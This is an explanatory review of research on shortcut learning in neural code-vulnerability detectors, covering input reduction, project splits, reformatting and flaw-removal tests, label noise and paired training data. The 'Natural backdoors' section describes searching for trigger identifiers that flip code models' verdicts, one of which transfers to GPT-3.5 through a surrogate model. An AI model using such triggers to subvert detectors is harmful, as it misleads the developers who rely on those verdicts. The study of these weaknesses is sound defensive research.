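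Suneja and colleagues show a real case with a similar result. The program copied 11 characters into a space for 10, and a model with an F1 score of 0.97 correctly classified it as vulnerable. The reduction removed the line that did the copying and cut the loop's header to `for (;;)`, but the model still classified the program as vulnerable.

### Signal-aware recall

Recall is the share of flawed programs that a model detects. Suneja and colleagues proposed a stricter version, signal-aware recall, which counts a detection only if the flaw is still there after the reduction. If a model detects 95 of 100 flawed programs, and the flaw survives the reduction in 58 of those 95 programs, its recall is 95% and its signal-aware recall is 58%.

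The researchers trained three kinds of small neural network on three collections of C and C++ functions. The convolutional network treats code like an image, the recurrent network reads it token by token, and the graph network takes a graph of the program's structure as input. Two of the collections, s-bAbI and Juliet, are synthetic, and the third comes from real GitHub projects such as OpenSSL.

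| Collection | Network | Recall | Signal-aware recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| s-bAbI | Convolutional | 95.4% | 58.4% |
| | Recurrent | 95.9% | 59.6% |
| | Graph | 99.7% | 62.7% |
| Juliet | Convolutional | 99.9% | 77.0% |
| | Recurrent | 98.6% | 76.0% |
| | Graph | 99.9% | 76.8% |
| GitHub | Convolutional | 54.9% | 46.2% |
| | Recurrent | 61.8% | 52.4% |
| | Graph | 69.8% | 60.8% |

On s-bAbI, more than a third of the detections didn't depend on the flaw. The share was smaller for the GitHub models, about 13 to 16%, but their overall accuracy was only 57 to 60%.

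On each synthetic collection, the three networks agreed on more than 90% of the programs where the flaw survived. Suneja and colleagues take this as a sign that very different networks learned the same quirks of the data. The agreement could also come from the compiler's rules, which are the same for all three networks and may make the flaw hard to delete from some programs without breaking the code.

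A program that can't be shortened at all still contains its flaw, so it presumably also counts in a model's favour. For the convolutional network on Juliet, this applied to 14% of the detected programs, mostly because they needed Windows files that the researchers' Linux machines lacked.

Signal-aware recall depends heavily on how the researchers check whether the flaw is still there. They mainly used Infer, a static analyser, but compared line numbers when Infer disagreed with the original label. Comparing lines counts the flaw as present even when only part of the faulty line remains. In a later experiment, one graph network's signal-aware recall on Juliet was 48.4% with this fallback and 12.8% without it. The gap between ordinary and signal-aware recall is therefore more informative than the exact figures.

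### Training in order of complexity

In that later experiment, reported in *Data-Driven and SE-assisted AI Model Signal-Awareness Enhancement and Introspection*, Suneja, Zhuang and colleagues (2021) tried to close the gap. They first changed only the order of the training programs, which is normally random. They put the simplest programs first, hoping the models would learn to recognize a flaw before having to find it among a lot of unrelated code. They ranked programs by length or by measures such as Halstead difficulty, which estimates how hard code is to write or understand.

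Ordering by difficulty raised the graph network's ratio of signal-aware recall to ordinary recall by 32% on s-bAbI, but didn't improve the other two networks. Ordering by complexity alone made no difference on Juliet and raised the ratio by only 3.5% on real code.

Adding simplified programs to the training data worked much better. Suneja and colleagues ran delta debugging on the training programs, this time keeping the versions that compiled and using Infer to label them as flawed or sound. On s-bAbI, the ratio for the graph network more than doubled, to about 96%. On Juliet, the network's signal-aware recall rose from 12.8% to 61.8%, but its F1 score stayed at 99.9, so an ordinary test would have shown no difference between the two models. Adding the same number of ordinary programs didn't have this effect.

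The gain is probably smaller than it looks, because the same procedure produced both the extra training programs and the test. Training on thousands of shortened programs, some of them labelled sound, directly prepares a model for what the test measures. On real code, the ratio rose by only 13.3%.

The s-bAbI results also hint that these models struggled with loops. Of the programs where the graph network always missed the flaw, however much extra data it was given, 88% had a loop, compared with 23% of those where it always captured the flaw.

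### Tokens that change a model's confidence

Researchers using reduction normally report only the tokens left at the end. In *Study of Distractors in Neural Models of Code*, Rabin, Hussain and colleagues (2023) instead examined the intermediate steps. They call tokens distractors if deleting them changes the model's probability for its answer by at least 0.1 without changing the answer itself. These tokens are part of the original program, unlike the distracting comments that researchers insert.

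In one example, a model predicting a function's name gave the correct name, `equals`, a probability of 0.32. Deleting one variable name and a dot raised the probability to 0.44. In another example, deleting the keywords `throw` and `new` lowered the probability of `addMember` from 0.86 to 0.75. The definition covers both cases, although only the tokens in the first example were reducing the probability of the correct name.

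Rabin and colleagues tested seven small models on 1,000 programs each. They found distractors in 46 to 55% of programs for flaw detection, 47% for code search, 65 to 75% for guessing function names, and 94 to 96% for finding where a programmer had used the wrong variable. For flaw detection, the most common distractors included `if`, `for`, `while`, `return`, `=` and the semicolon.

That list is weak evidence of a keyword shortcut. Tokens such as `if` and `=` are so common in code that they would rank high in almost any count of deleted tokens. The algorithm also deletes tokens in groups, from programs it has already shortened, so a neighbouring token may have caused the change in probability. And since keywords affect what a program does, a good model's confidence ought to change when an `if` is deleted.

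### WheaCha

A fragment of code can be enough to produce a prediction even when the prediction on the full code barely depends on it. *WheaCha* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2021) gives the example of a Java method that adds an item to a list. A model correctly predicted the method's name, `addItem`, and predicted the same name when given only the line `log("Add item;")`, so reduction could have ended at that line. But deleting the line from the full method barely changed the model's probabilities.

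They therefore look for the smallest part of the program that is both sufficient, meaning the model gives the same answer from that part alone, and necessary, meaning the answer changes when that part is missing. They call this part the wheat and the rest chaff. For `addItem`, the wheat was `mItems.add()`.

To find it, their tool tries single statements first, then pairs, then groups of three. In more than a million programs, it never needed more than three statements. It then trims these statements by deleting names or replacing them with a word the model has never seen.

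Wang and colleagues ran the tool on four models, two of them on several collections of Java code. The last three columns show how often the wheat consisted only of names, included a larger expression such as a function call, or depended on information about how data moves through the program. Only the two graph models, seq-GNN and GGNN, received this information.

| Model | Task | Average tokens | Names only | Expressions | Data flow |
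|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| code2vec | Naming a method | 8.5–9.9 | 50–59% | 41–50% | n/a |
| seq-GNN | Naming a method | 5.7–6.8 | 64–78% | 22–33% | 1–3% |
| GGNN | Finding a misused variable | 6.8 | 53% | 46% | 0.5% |
| CodeBERT | Describing code | 6.8 | 49% | 51% | n/a |

Even the graph models rarely needed data-flow information. For one sorting method, the wheat was only the variable name `swapped`. This name is a good clue because some sorting methods use it for a variable that records whether they have exchanged two items. But the model would presumably have given the same answer even if the loop didn't sort anything.

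These results fit what Shen and colleagues later found about borrowed names. They are weaker evidence about predicting program properties, because the tasks were naming and describing code, where names are legitimate evidence. The models also predate 2021, and the largest, CodeBERT, is tiny by current standards.

Other explanation methods would have selected different tokens. Integrated Gradients, a popular method, scores each token by how strongly it affects the model's output. The top 10% of tokens by this score contained all of the wheat in only 2 to 8% of programs. When tokens were ranked by attention, the weights a model gives to parts of its input, the figure was 38 to 53%. Each method defines importance differently, so these results don't prove the other methods wrong, but a list of "important tokens" is hard to interpret without knowing which definition produced it.

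### Whether reduced programs are too unnatural

A model trained on ordinary functions has seen little code like `void f() { for (;;) ; }`, so its prediction for this fragment may be close to arbitrary. The prediction would then be evidence of how the model handles strange fragments, but not of why it flagged the original program.

Requiring every version to compile helps only a little, since a program can compile and still be very odd. The search makes the problem worse because it tries many versions and needs only one flawless version that the model flags as vulnerable. Suppose a model wrongly flags 5% of flawless programs, and the search tries 20 of them. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrong flag would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A model could therefore be right about most flawless fragments and still have low signal-aware recall.

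To test the objection, Wang and colleagues cut up training programs the way their tool does, then asked 458 students and 84 professional developers whether the original label still suited each fragment. Fragments that no longer suited their label got a new one. They then retrained the models on the original programs plus the fragments, so that fragments would be familiar, and looked for the wheat again. It was exactly the same for 92 to 97% of the test programs. They conclude that the fragments hadn't been too strange for the original models, because those models had already learned small local patterns.

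For Sivand, an earlier tool that looks only for sufficient tokens, the explanations stayed the same for just 38 to 46% of programs. The makers of a rival tool made this comparison using fragments from their own procedure, which may have favoured their tool. But the result agrees with the `log` example. A search for any sufficient fragment can find many different ones, and which one it finds may depend on small details of the model.

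The retraining didn't cover the flaw detectors that Suneja and colleagues tested, so the objection still applies to them. I trust their results as evidence that the models didn't analyse overflows correctly, since a model that did would never flag an empty loop as an overflow. The results are weaker evidence about which cue led to a given verdict on an ordinary program.

A small repair gives a more natural test. In the invented example, changing `<=` to `<` removes the overflow and leaves an ordinary function. If a model still predicts "vulnerable", it is wrong, and unfamiliar input can't explain the error. Reduction is more useful earlier, when researchers don't yet know which tokens to suspect.

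### Natural backdoors

Researchers can also search in the opposite direction, for a name that changes a model's answer on many programs when added to them. In an ordinary backdoor attack, someone plants such a trigger by tampering with the training data. In *Securing Code Understanding* (June 2026), Chen, Sun and colleagues looked for triggers that nobody had planted. They define natural backdoors as "vulnerabilities in benignly trained models" that can cause biased or incorrect predictions when an input has certain trigger-like features.

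Their search starts with a target answer y and a set of ordinary programs c. It then looks for a trigger t that minimises the model f's average loss on that answer:

average over c of Loss( f(c with t inserted), y )

The trigger replaces a variable or function name. The table shows how often the best triggers produced the target answer in programs where the model had originally given a different one. The last two rows are averages over four targets, such as changing "open" to "close" in a description or `==` to `!=` in a repair.

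| Change | CodeBERT | CodeT5 | UniXcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Defective" to "sound" | 57.2% | 9.9% | 73.8% |
| "Sound" to "defective" | 18.1% | 2.8% | 62.3% |
| Opposite word in a description | 5.8% | 13.3% | 3.6% |
| Opposite symbol in a repair | 5.8% | 3.1% | 2.3% |

The large effects are all in defect detection, where the three models were right only 60 to 66% of the time without any trigger. Predictions that are wrong this often may be easy to change. By comparison, planted triggers worked almost every time.

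Chen and colleagues trace the triggers to spurious correlations in the training data. For each token, they calculated the share x of its occurrences that came with the target label, then compared it with the mean μ and standard deviation σ over all tokens:

z = (x − μ) / σ

A token counts as biased if its z is above 3. In code search and description, every trigger examined contained at least one biased token. One trigger, `align_FN_loads_sam_filename`, pushed code up the results for searches containing the word "file". Its biased token was `filename` (z = 6.5). Code with the whole trigger ranked on average 31% of the way down the list, compared with 41% when `filename` was removed. Deleting the other tokens generally had less effect. Changing training settings such as the learning rate hardly affected the defect-detection triggers, which also suggests that the data is their source.

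Biased tokens on their own did only slightly better than random ones, so the triggers depend on particular combinations. Some of these combinations are hardly natural. The trigger that made CodeBERT classify a defective function as non-defective was `Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice`, and the word `Choice` doesn't occur in that data set. By contrast, any sensible search tool would use the link between `filename` and "file", but this link becomes a problem when it outweighs the rest of the code. In one case, renaming `path` to `filename` moved a snippet with a hard-coded, password-like key from sixth to second place for the query "Read credentials from file".

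The work adds little about current code models. Besides the three older models, the researchers tested StarCoder with 1 billion parameters, DeepSeek-Coder with 1.3 billion, and GPT-3.5, but only on describing code. On average, triggers worked in 5.4% of cases for StarCoder and 7.1% for DeepSeek-Coder. For GPT-3.5, the researchers trained a small model to imitate it and searched that model for triggers. One of these triggers also worked on GPT-3.5, in 12% of cases, and two others failed. So an attacker can sometimes find a trigger without access to a model's internals, but this is weak evidence even for GPT-3.5.

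### When two features always coincide

In the invented training set with `while`, a hundred programs did not fit the pattern, so a model could reduce its training error by using more than the keyword. If a cue and a property coincide in every training example, both fit the data equally well, and which one the model learns depends on which is easier to learn.

In 2026, researchers deliberately created this situation with passages of text. In one case, they trained a classifier to separate Spanish passages containing code from English prose. They then tested it on Spanish prose and on English passages with code, where language and the presence of code imply different labels, and it classified them by language.

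They repeated this with 37 features, including emotional tone, lying, capital letters and a planted random string, which gave 663 usable pairs. The main model was Qwen3-1.7B. They used two training methods, fine-tuning the whole model and training a probe, which is a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. The concept activation vectors in the experiment on comments came from the same kind of classifier.

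The results of all these contests fit a simple rule. Give each feature A a single number s(A), its strength. Then

D(A, B) ≈ s(A) − s(B)

where D is the average log-odds with which the classifier follows A rather than B when the two disagree. If language had a strength of 8 and code a strength of 3, the difference of 5 would mean odds of about e⁵, or 148 to 1, in favour of language. To test the rule, the researchers left out one pair at a time, calculated the strengths from the others, and predicted the missing result. They got the winner right for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes.

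There is a neat reason why this should work for probes. Suppose that being Spanish rather than English shifts the average activations by u from a midpoint m, and containing code shifts them by v. The two training classes then lie at m + u + v and m − u − v, and a simple probe measures how far a passage lies along the direction u + v. Spanish prose lies at m + u − v, so its score relative to the midpoint is

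(u − v) · (u + v) = |u|² − |v|²

The score is positive (the probe follows the language) exactly when language shifts the activations more than code does. This held less well for fine-tuning, whose ranking of the features agreed only moderately with the probes' ranking (rank correlation 0.63).

The strongest features appeared throughout a passage, such as its language or the replacement of letters with digits. Lying, harmful advice and flattery were among the weakest. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually moved a fine-tuned model towards using it, but barely affected a probe. Examples in which the features disagreed also helped, and their number mattered more than their share of the training data.

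One of the experiment's features was whether a passage contained code, but the experiment didn't study properties of programs. Its results make it plausible that a model would rely on a visible cue, such as a word repeated in every comment, rather than on an overflow that depends on one comparison. Testing this would require training a model on programs where the word and the overflow always occur together, then trying it on programs that contain only one of them.

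## Accuracy on code from unseen projects

Developers want a flaw detector that works on their own software, but detectors are usually tested on randomly held-out functions, where shortcuts that fail on other code raise the score. Accuracy usually drops on code from projects or sources absent from the training data. Shortcuts are only one possible cause of this drop, because duplicated functions, wrong labels and short inputs can also make test results misleading.

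### Random splits and project splits

Suppose researchers randomly set aside 10% of a collection of functions as a test set. A project with 50 functions has only a 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, chance of ending up entirely in the training set, so almost every project of that size has functions in both sets. Functions from one project tend to share helper functions, name prefixes and layout. In the source code of PHP, for example, many names begin with `zend_`. If most of the PHP functions in the collection have flaws, a model can learn to link `zend_` with flaws, which will raise its accuracy on the PHP functions in the test set.

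A project split puts all of a project's functions in either the training set or the test set. If PHP is only in the training set, learning to associate its `zend_` prefix with flaws doesn't help a model on the test set.

Some researchers split the data by date instead. In *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection*, Li, Qi and colleagues (2025) group functions by type of flaw, sort each group by date, and divide it 8:1:1 into training, validation and test data. This keeps similar fixes from a single update out of both the training and test sets at once, as happens with random splits. They also warn that a random split can put a repaired function in the training set and its flawed original in the test set. But that leak could just as well lower the score, since a model that memorised the repaired version might label the nearly identical original safe. A date split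 doesn't separate projects, so a model can still use a project's vocabulary to do better on the test.

### Project-specific cues

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Project-Specific Bias in Neural Code Models*, compared results on familiar and unseen projects for two tasks: detecting flaws and inferring the types of variables. These are CodeBERT's accuracies in the first version of the study, from 2022:

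| Task | Familiar projects | Unseen projects | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type inference | 62.88% | 51.20% | −11.68 |
| Flaw detection | 81.66% | 64.01% | −17.65 |

If random guessing scores 50% on flaw detection, CodeBERT lost more than half of its advantage over guessing when the projects were new.

Li, Li and colleagues attribute the gap to project-specific shortcuts. Their measure, Cond-Idf, combines how closely a token goes with a label and how specific the token is to particular projects. The name suggests conditional probability and inverse document frequency, a quantity from text search that gives more weight to words found in few documents. With projects in place of documents, a simple score of this kind for a token t and a label y is

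score(t, y) = P(y | t) × ln(N / n)

Here P(y | t) is the share of functions containing t that have the label y, N is the number of projects, and n is the number of projects in which t occurs. The following example uses invented numbers for 100 projects:

| Token | Projects containing it | Share of its functions with a flaw | Score for "flawed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return` | 100 | 50% | 0.5 × ln 1 = 0 |
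| `strcpy` | 80 | 60% | 0.6 × ln 1.25 = 0.13 |
| `zq_copy` | 2 | 60% | 0.6 × ln 50 = 2.35 |
| `zq_buf` | 2 | 90% | 0.9 × ln 50 = 3.52 |

`strcpy` is a standard C function that copies text without checking whether there is room for it. `strcpy` and `zq_copy` appear with flaws equally often, but `strcpy` scores much lower because most projects use it, so what a model learns about it also helps on new ones.

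A link with a high score isn't necessarily a coincidence. `zq_copy` might be one project's own unsafe copying function, in which case it would be good evidence of a flaw in that project but useless in projects that don't call it.

Li, Li and colleagues found a strong correlation between Cond-Idf and the models' behaviour, and concluded that models tend to use spurious cues unless something in their training discourages it. The correlation supports this explanation but doesn't prove that the high-scoring tokens caused the gap, since the unseen projects might also have been harder. Researchers could check this by training another model on some functions from those projects and testing it on the rest.

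Renaming provides more direct evidence. In the CREAM experiments, random names lowered CodeBERT's accuracy in detecting flaws by 6.3 points. These experiments used different data from the comparison that found the 17.65-point gap, so we can't tell how much of that gap comes from names.

Li, Li and colleagues also propose a correction that regularises the model (restrains what it learns) during training, using underlying logical relations among the training examples. The idea seems to be that two functions can work in the same way even if their projects use different words. On both tasks, they report better results on unseen projects and more resistance to deliberately altered inputs, with no loss of accuracy on familiar projects. The last result matters because a correction could also narrow the gap between familiar and unseen projects just by making the model worse on familiar ones.

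*Evaluating the Out-of-Domain Generalization in Source Code Vulnerability Detection* (Viet et al., 2026) found that the accuracy and F1 scores of vulnerability detectors fell by 10 to 25% on code from other domains. The detectors included traditional models based on word counts and models based on CodeBERT. CodeBERT's 17.65-point loss in the project-bias study was a relative drop of 22%, which is within that range.

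### Formatting, control flow and names

A project split shows that a model does worse on new code, but not which features of the old code it relied on. *Broken Promises* (Imgrund, Ganz and colleagues, 2023) examined three superficial features: coding style, control flow and naming. Control flow is the order in which a program's steps run, and programmers can often change it without affecting the result.

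The data came from Big-Vul, a collection of C and C++ functions, about 7% of them labeled vulnerable. Five detectors were trained on the original code, then tested on altered versions of the test functions. Some versions were reformatted in one of four common styles. Others had variables renamed and comments removed, and the most heavily altered also had unneeded statements added and numbers rewritten.

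The table shows balanced accuracy, which averages the share of vulnerable functions a model flags and the share of clean functions it does not flag. Random guessing scores 50%. CodeT5+ (223 million parameters) and LineVul (249 million) are language models. ReVeal and CGIN work on graphs of the program, and StackLSTM is an older kind of network that reads tokens in order.

| Model | Original | Reformatted only | Renamed, no comments | Disguised | Adjusted |
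|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | 94.6% | 59.0–59.2% | 50.7% | 53.6% | 59.1% |
| LineVul | 93.1% | 57.7–59.0% | 50.4% | 52.1% | 58.7% |
| ReVeal | 63.6% | 63.4–63.6% | 62.3% | 50.5% | 64.2% |
| CGIN | 61.6% | 60.4–63.4% | 58.0% | 59.4% | 61.6% |
| StackLSTM | 62.8% | 62.8% | 61.0% | 50.7% | 64.8% |

For the last column, Imgrund and colleagues combined a model's predictions for different versions of the same function:

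adjusted prediction = Σ P(a) × (prediction for version a)

The weight P(a) reflects the probability that a separate language model assigns to version a, so natural-looking code counts for more. Suppose five versions have equal weights, and a detector gives the original a 90% probability of being vulnerable and each of the other four 30%. The adjusted probability is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30% = 42%, which changes the verdict to "clean".

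The relative change in accuracy, called the confounding effect, was −38% for CodeT5+ and −37% for LineVul. Both models lost about four fifths of their advantage over guessing.

Reformatting alone accounts for nearly all of this loss. It leaves names and logic intact, and layout almost never affects what C code does. A 35-point drop therefore suggests that layout alone was almost enough to predict the label in this collection. Imgrund and colleagues point out that projects differ in style, but an effect this large may also come from how the functions were collected or stored.

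The effect of names is harder to judge from this experiment because the renaming step also removed comments. After that step, the two language models scored a further 7 to 9 points lower than on most of the reformatted versions. Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge that names can carry legitimate information about flaws. When the renamed code was also reformatted, CodeT5+ fell to 37%, well below guessing, so the remaining cues must have misled it.

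One PHP function shows LineVul relying on a lexical cue. LineVul correctly classified the function as vulnerable, but gave the most weight to a harmless line that fills a small table with zeros. The actual flaw was an unchecked type conversion of a variable a few lines later. In the training data, the combination of `float`, `{{` and `}}` from the harmless line occurred in 198 vulnerable functions and 67 clean ones, so 75% of the functions containing it were vulnerable, over ten times the share in the whole collection. Changing the layout and writing the numbers differently made LineVul classify the function as clean, although the flaw was still there.

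The weights a model gives to lines of code are only a rough guide to its reasoning. CodeT5+ gave the most weight to a faulty line in 39% of vulnerable functions with the original layout and up to 45% after reformatting, compared with 26 to 29% when lines were ranked at random. But two other versions of CodeT5+, trained on differently prepared code, had exactly the same scores. The ranking therefore seems to come from the model all three started with, and is weak evidence of how they reached their predictions.

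Finally, Imgrund and colleagues tested LineVul on another collection of flaws from Chromium and Debian. Its balanced accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing. A version trained on uniformly formatted code reached 64%, which supports the view that layout was part of the problem. The adjusted accuracy of 58.7% had still overestimated the original model's accuracy on this code.

### Keeping the flaw and removing it

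Das, Fabiha and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Learning the Right Features?*, tested two kinds of change to C and C++ programs. Reformatting changes a possible cue but keeps the flaw, while the other kind removes the flaw and keeps nearly everything else. The programs came from SARD, a large public collection whose comments mark where each flaw arises and how to fix it.

They wrote rules for ten common flaws. One rule covers programs that copy more bytes into a block of memory than it can hold. In an example from SARD, the program reserves 10 bytes and then copies ten integers into them. If each integer takes 4 bytes, the program writes 40 bytes. The possible changes are:

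| Version | Bytes reserved | Bytes copied | Flawed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 40 | Yes |
| Flaw kept, less space | 9 | 40 | Yes |
| Flaw kept, more copied | 10 | 41 | Yes |
| Flaw removed, more space | 40 | 40 | No |
| Flaw removed, less copied | 10 | 10 | No |

Das and colleagues trained five detectors on SARD and applied such changes automatically, checking 363 files by hand. Averaging their results over the types of flaw gives these figures for each detector:

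| Detector | Verdict changed although the flaw remained | "Vulnerable" verdict kept after removal of the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| DeepWukong | 1.4% | 72% |
| ReVeal | 1.3% | 90% |
| DeepDFA | 2.4% | 89% |
| LineVul | 0% | 100% |
| SySeVR | 6.2% | 70% |
| Average | about 2% | about 84% |

A detector can score 2% without finding the flaw. A program that always answered "vulnerable" would score a perfect 0%, and so would a detector that flags every call to the copying function `memcpy` without looking at the sizes. The right answer stays the same as long as the flaw is in place, so this test can't distinguish a model that has found the flaw from one that ignores it. Removing the flaw should distinguish them, because only the model that found it should change its answer. The 84% therefore shows that most of the "vulnerable" verdicts didn't depend on the flaw.

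Combining the two tests into one score can hide this again. Das and colleagues score a detector by the share of all changes to which it reacts correctly. For flaws involving a missing check for negative array indexes, LineVul never changed its verdict when the flaw was removed, but it still scored 86 to 87% because most of the changes in that group kept the flaw.

Unfamiliar input, the main concern with input reduction, probably did not cause most of these failures, because SARD itself contains repaired programs of the same kind.

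There were exceptions. When Das and colleagues removed calls to risky functions that read input, DeepWukong and SySeVR changed their predictions every time. SySeVR also changed 92% of its predictions when they removed a double free, in which a program releases the same memory twice. But it changed 36% of its predictions when the double free remained, so some of its apparent success may come from unstable predictions.

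A separate set of changes suggests what the detectors used instead. Das and colleagues added the line `if(0==1) return;` to the start of functions. The condition is never true, so the line doesn't change what the function does, but it lowered DeepWukong's recall by 29% and ReVeal's by 21%. They found impossible conditions such as `if(5!=5)` in the repairs in 326 SARD files, and suggest that the detectors had learned to associate such conditions with repaired code, a spurious correlation that comes from how SARD was built.

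Replacing names with neutral ones lowered LineVul's precision (the share of flagged functions that are flawed) by 68% but left its recall almost unchanged. It flagged about as many flawed functions as before but many more sound ones, so the original names must have helped it recognise sound code.

### Duplicates, wrong labels and short inputs

A detector can fail on new code for reasons other than shortcuts. In *Data and Context Matter*, Safdar, Mateen and colleagues (2025) reviewed the main collections of flawed code and found serious problems with duplicates and labels. In one collection, D2A, an average of 84% of the functions for each flaw type are duplicates, compared with less than 1% in two others. If copies of the same function are in both the training and test sets, a model can classify the test copies using memorized training examples.

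For Big-Vul, they cite an estimate of 12.7% duplicates. Suppose a model recalls every duplicate correctly and is right on 60% of the other functions. Its accuracy is then 0.127 × 100% + 0.873 × 60%, or about 65%. Exact copies would therefore raise its score by about 5 points, far less than the 35 points that CodeT5+ lost through reformatting. Near-copies could add to this, but duplicates alone are a poor explanation for such a large drop.

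Wrong labels are a bigger problem in Big-Vul. Many collections label a function vulnerable if a security fix changed it, even if the programmer only tidied it up. Safdar and colleagues cite a manual check that found only about 25% of Big-Vul's labels correct. If this rate applies to the functions labelled vulnerable and all the other labels are correct, a perfect detector would flag 25% of the functions labelled vulnerable and none of the rest, for a measured balanced accuracy of (25 + 100)/2 = 62.5%.

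CodeT5+ scored 94.6% on this collection. If the labels are anywhere near that inaccurate, the model must have learned patterns that correlate with the labels rather than with the flaws. By the same calculation, the lower scores, at an adjusted accuracy of about 60%, may be close to the best that such labels allow, so they aren't a reliable estimate of how well the detectors recognise flaws.

Truncating a function to fit a model's input limit can make its label wrong. Many older models accept at most 512 tokens. If a function has 900 tokens and the faulty line comes at token 700, the model receives only harmless code with the label "vulnerable". Li, Qi and colleagues found that this produces a non-negligible number of label errors. Truncation may also encourage shortcuts, because the remaining text contains names and formatting that predict the label but no flaw that could explain it.

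A detector can also score worse because flaws are rarer in the new data. Safdar and colleagues report that two detectors, VulDeePecker and SySeVR, had F1 scores of about 85% on their usual data but only 12% and 19% on the ReVeal collection, where about 10% of functions are flawed. A detector that finds 85% of flawed functions and wrongly flags 15% of sound ones would have an F1 of 85% if half the functions were flawed, but about 53% on ReVeal, even with the same ability to tell them apart. The reported drops were much larger. Flagging every function would have scored 18%, so the two detectors had lost nearly all of their usefulness on this data.

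Each of these causes calls for a different check:

| Cause | Check |
|---|---|
| Shortcut | Change the cue and keep the flaw, then remove the flaw and keep the cue |
| Duplicates | Delete copies and near-copies, then repeat the test |
| Wrong labels | Have experts recheck a sample of functions |
| Short input | Compare functions that fit with functions that the model has to cut |
| Different share of flaws | Compare detection and false-alarm rates instead of F1 |

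Safdar and colleagues tried to fix several problems at once by building VulGate, a dataset of 236,663 functions from 792 projects. It has few duplicates and about as many vulnerable functions as safe ones. Most examples have a close counterpart with the opposite label, sometimes differing by a single token. Their best model accepts 1,024 tokens. They report that its performance fell by only 4 to 6% on PrimeVul, another dataset, whereas earlier studies found drops of 40 to 70% on unseen data.

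This suggests that better data and longer inputs can prevent much of the usual drop, but the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed, because the earlier studies used different models and data. VulGate also includes functions from PrimeVul, so the small loss is good evidence of generalisation only if the training data excluded the test functions and their near-copies.

Li, Qi and colleagues also found evidence against a simple explanation based on names. They tested 18 models with up to 34 billion parameters, and most still performed reasonably well when neutral symbols replaced the names. They conclude that the models don't rely only on words in the text. But most models did worse after other changes that preserved the code's meaning, and small differences in how the training and test code had been standardised also caused problems. A model can be robust to new names and still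 depend on layout or familiar ways of writing the same logic.

### Models that only receive a prompt

Most of these results come from classifiers trained on thousands of functions labeled "vulnerable" or "clean". A general model that only receives a prompt hasn't had this training, so it has had much less opportunity to learn that a certain layout goes with "vulnerable" in Big-Vul, or that `if(5!=5)` marks a repair in SARD. The size of the drops therefore doesn't carry over to prompted models.

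*SimSCOOD* (2022) supports this distinction, although it tested code generation rather than flaw detection. After fine-tuning, models lost as much as 90% of their performance on unfamiliar kinds of code, even though their original training had included similar examples. Full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's weights, and LoRA, which trains only a small set of added ones, worked about equally well on familiar code, but LoRA did significantly better on unfamiliar code. It seems that fine-tuning on a narrow collection can make a model worse at using what it learned in its original training, and prompting doesn't require fine-tuning.

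Prompted models have a different problem because they have already seen much public code in training. Splitting the data by project is of little use if the model has seen every project, perhaps along with the public description of each flaw. Li, Qi and colleagues therefore collected new C and C++ functions that programmers had committed after the models' training data ended. The models can't have memorised the answers for those functions, but they may still have seen many of the projects.

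Prompted models also respond to cues, as the experiments with authors' names and false assurances showed. A project split wouldn't reveal these cues, because they came from the prompt or from general training. Removing the flaw is a more useful test here because it doesn't depend on where a cue came from. In one small example, most of the prompted configurations that Rahman and Sakib tested on blockchain programs flagged the secure version almost as often as the flawed ones. These models hadn't learned a shortcut from a labelled collection, but their verdicts depended on the flaw almost as little as the trained classifiers' verdicts did.

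## Training methods that reduce reliance on shortcuts

If a detector still labels a function vulnerable after it has been repaired, its training may never have required it to distinguish the two versions. One remedy is to train it on pairs of flawed and repaired functions. Other methods try to block particular cues or train a model on execution traces.

### Near-identical pairs with opposite labels

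If two functions share their names, layout and project but only one has a flaw, a rule that uses only those shared features predicts the same label for both and is right about exactly one. On a training set made entirely of such pairs, the rule is right half the time, which is no better than guessing.

Egea, Halder and Dutta (2025), in *VISION*, made pairs for one class of flaw, improper input validation, in which a program uses outside input without adequate checks. They started with 13,778 C functions from PrimeVul, of which only 429 had the flaw. GPT-4o-mini then rewrote each function with as few changes as possible so that its label flipped. One sound function contained this line:

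```
return net_cmd(pn, NET_GET_RATE, NULL, 0);
```

In the flawed twin, GPT-4o-mini added a parameter called `user_input` and passed it to `net_cmd` unchecked.

Egea and colleagues trained graph networks, not language models, on different mixes of original and rewritten functions. They repeated the rarer kinds of function so that both labels were equally common, then tested each network on the same set of unseen pairs.

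Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model classifies both functions correctly. Guessing each label by coin toss would score 25% on average, and giving every function the same label would score 0%.

Worst-group accuracy shows whether a good average hides a kind of function on which the model fails. An algorithm sorts the functions into k clusters by the model's internal representations, and each cluster is then split into flawed and sound functions. Leaving out groups with less than 1% of the data, the measure is

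WGA = lowest value, over all groups, of (correct verdicts in the group) / (functions in the group)

The table gives results for four training mixes, with k = 4 for the last column.

| Original / rewritten | Accuracy | Both right | Both called vulnerable | Both called sound | Both wrong | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 51.8% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 95.4% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 60 / 40 | 97.8% | 93.7% | 6.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 87.0% |
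| 50 / 50 | 96.0% | 95.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 3.8% | 85.5% |
| 0 / 100 | 79.9% | 41.5% | 57.4% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 50.3% |

Training on the half-and-half mix raised pairwise accuracy from 4.5% to 95.8% and worst-group accuracy from 0.7% to 85.5%. The starting values were low because, when trained only on originals, the network classified almost everything as sound. That training set contained only about 340 different flawed functions, so a lack of examples could explain the failure just as well as a shortcut.

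The pairs may also have introduced a new shortcut. GPT-4o-mini wrote 97% of the flawed functions, so a network that labelled every rewritten function vulnerable and every original safe would get both verdicts right in about 97% of pairs and both wrong in the other 3%. The half-and-half network's results are very close to that. Repeating the rarer kinds of function in training discourages a network from using this rule, but it could memorise the repeated functions and still apply the rule to new ones. The 60/40 mix is better evidence of real learning, because its network never got both verdicts wrong, whereas a network following the rule would have done so in every pair with a flawed original.

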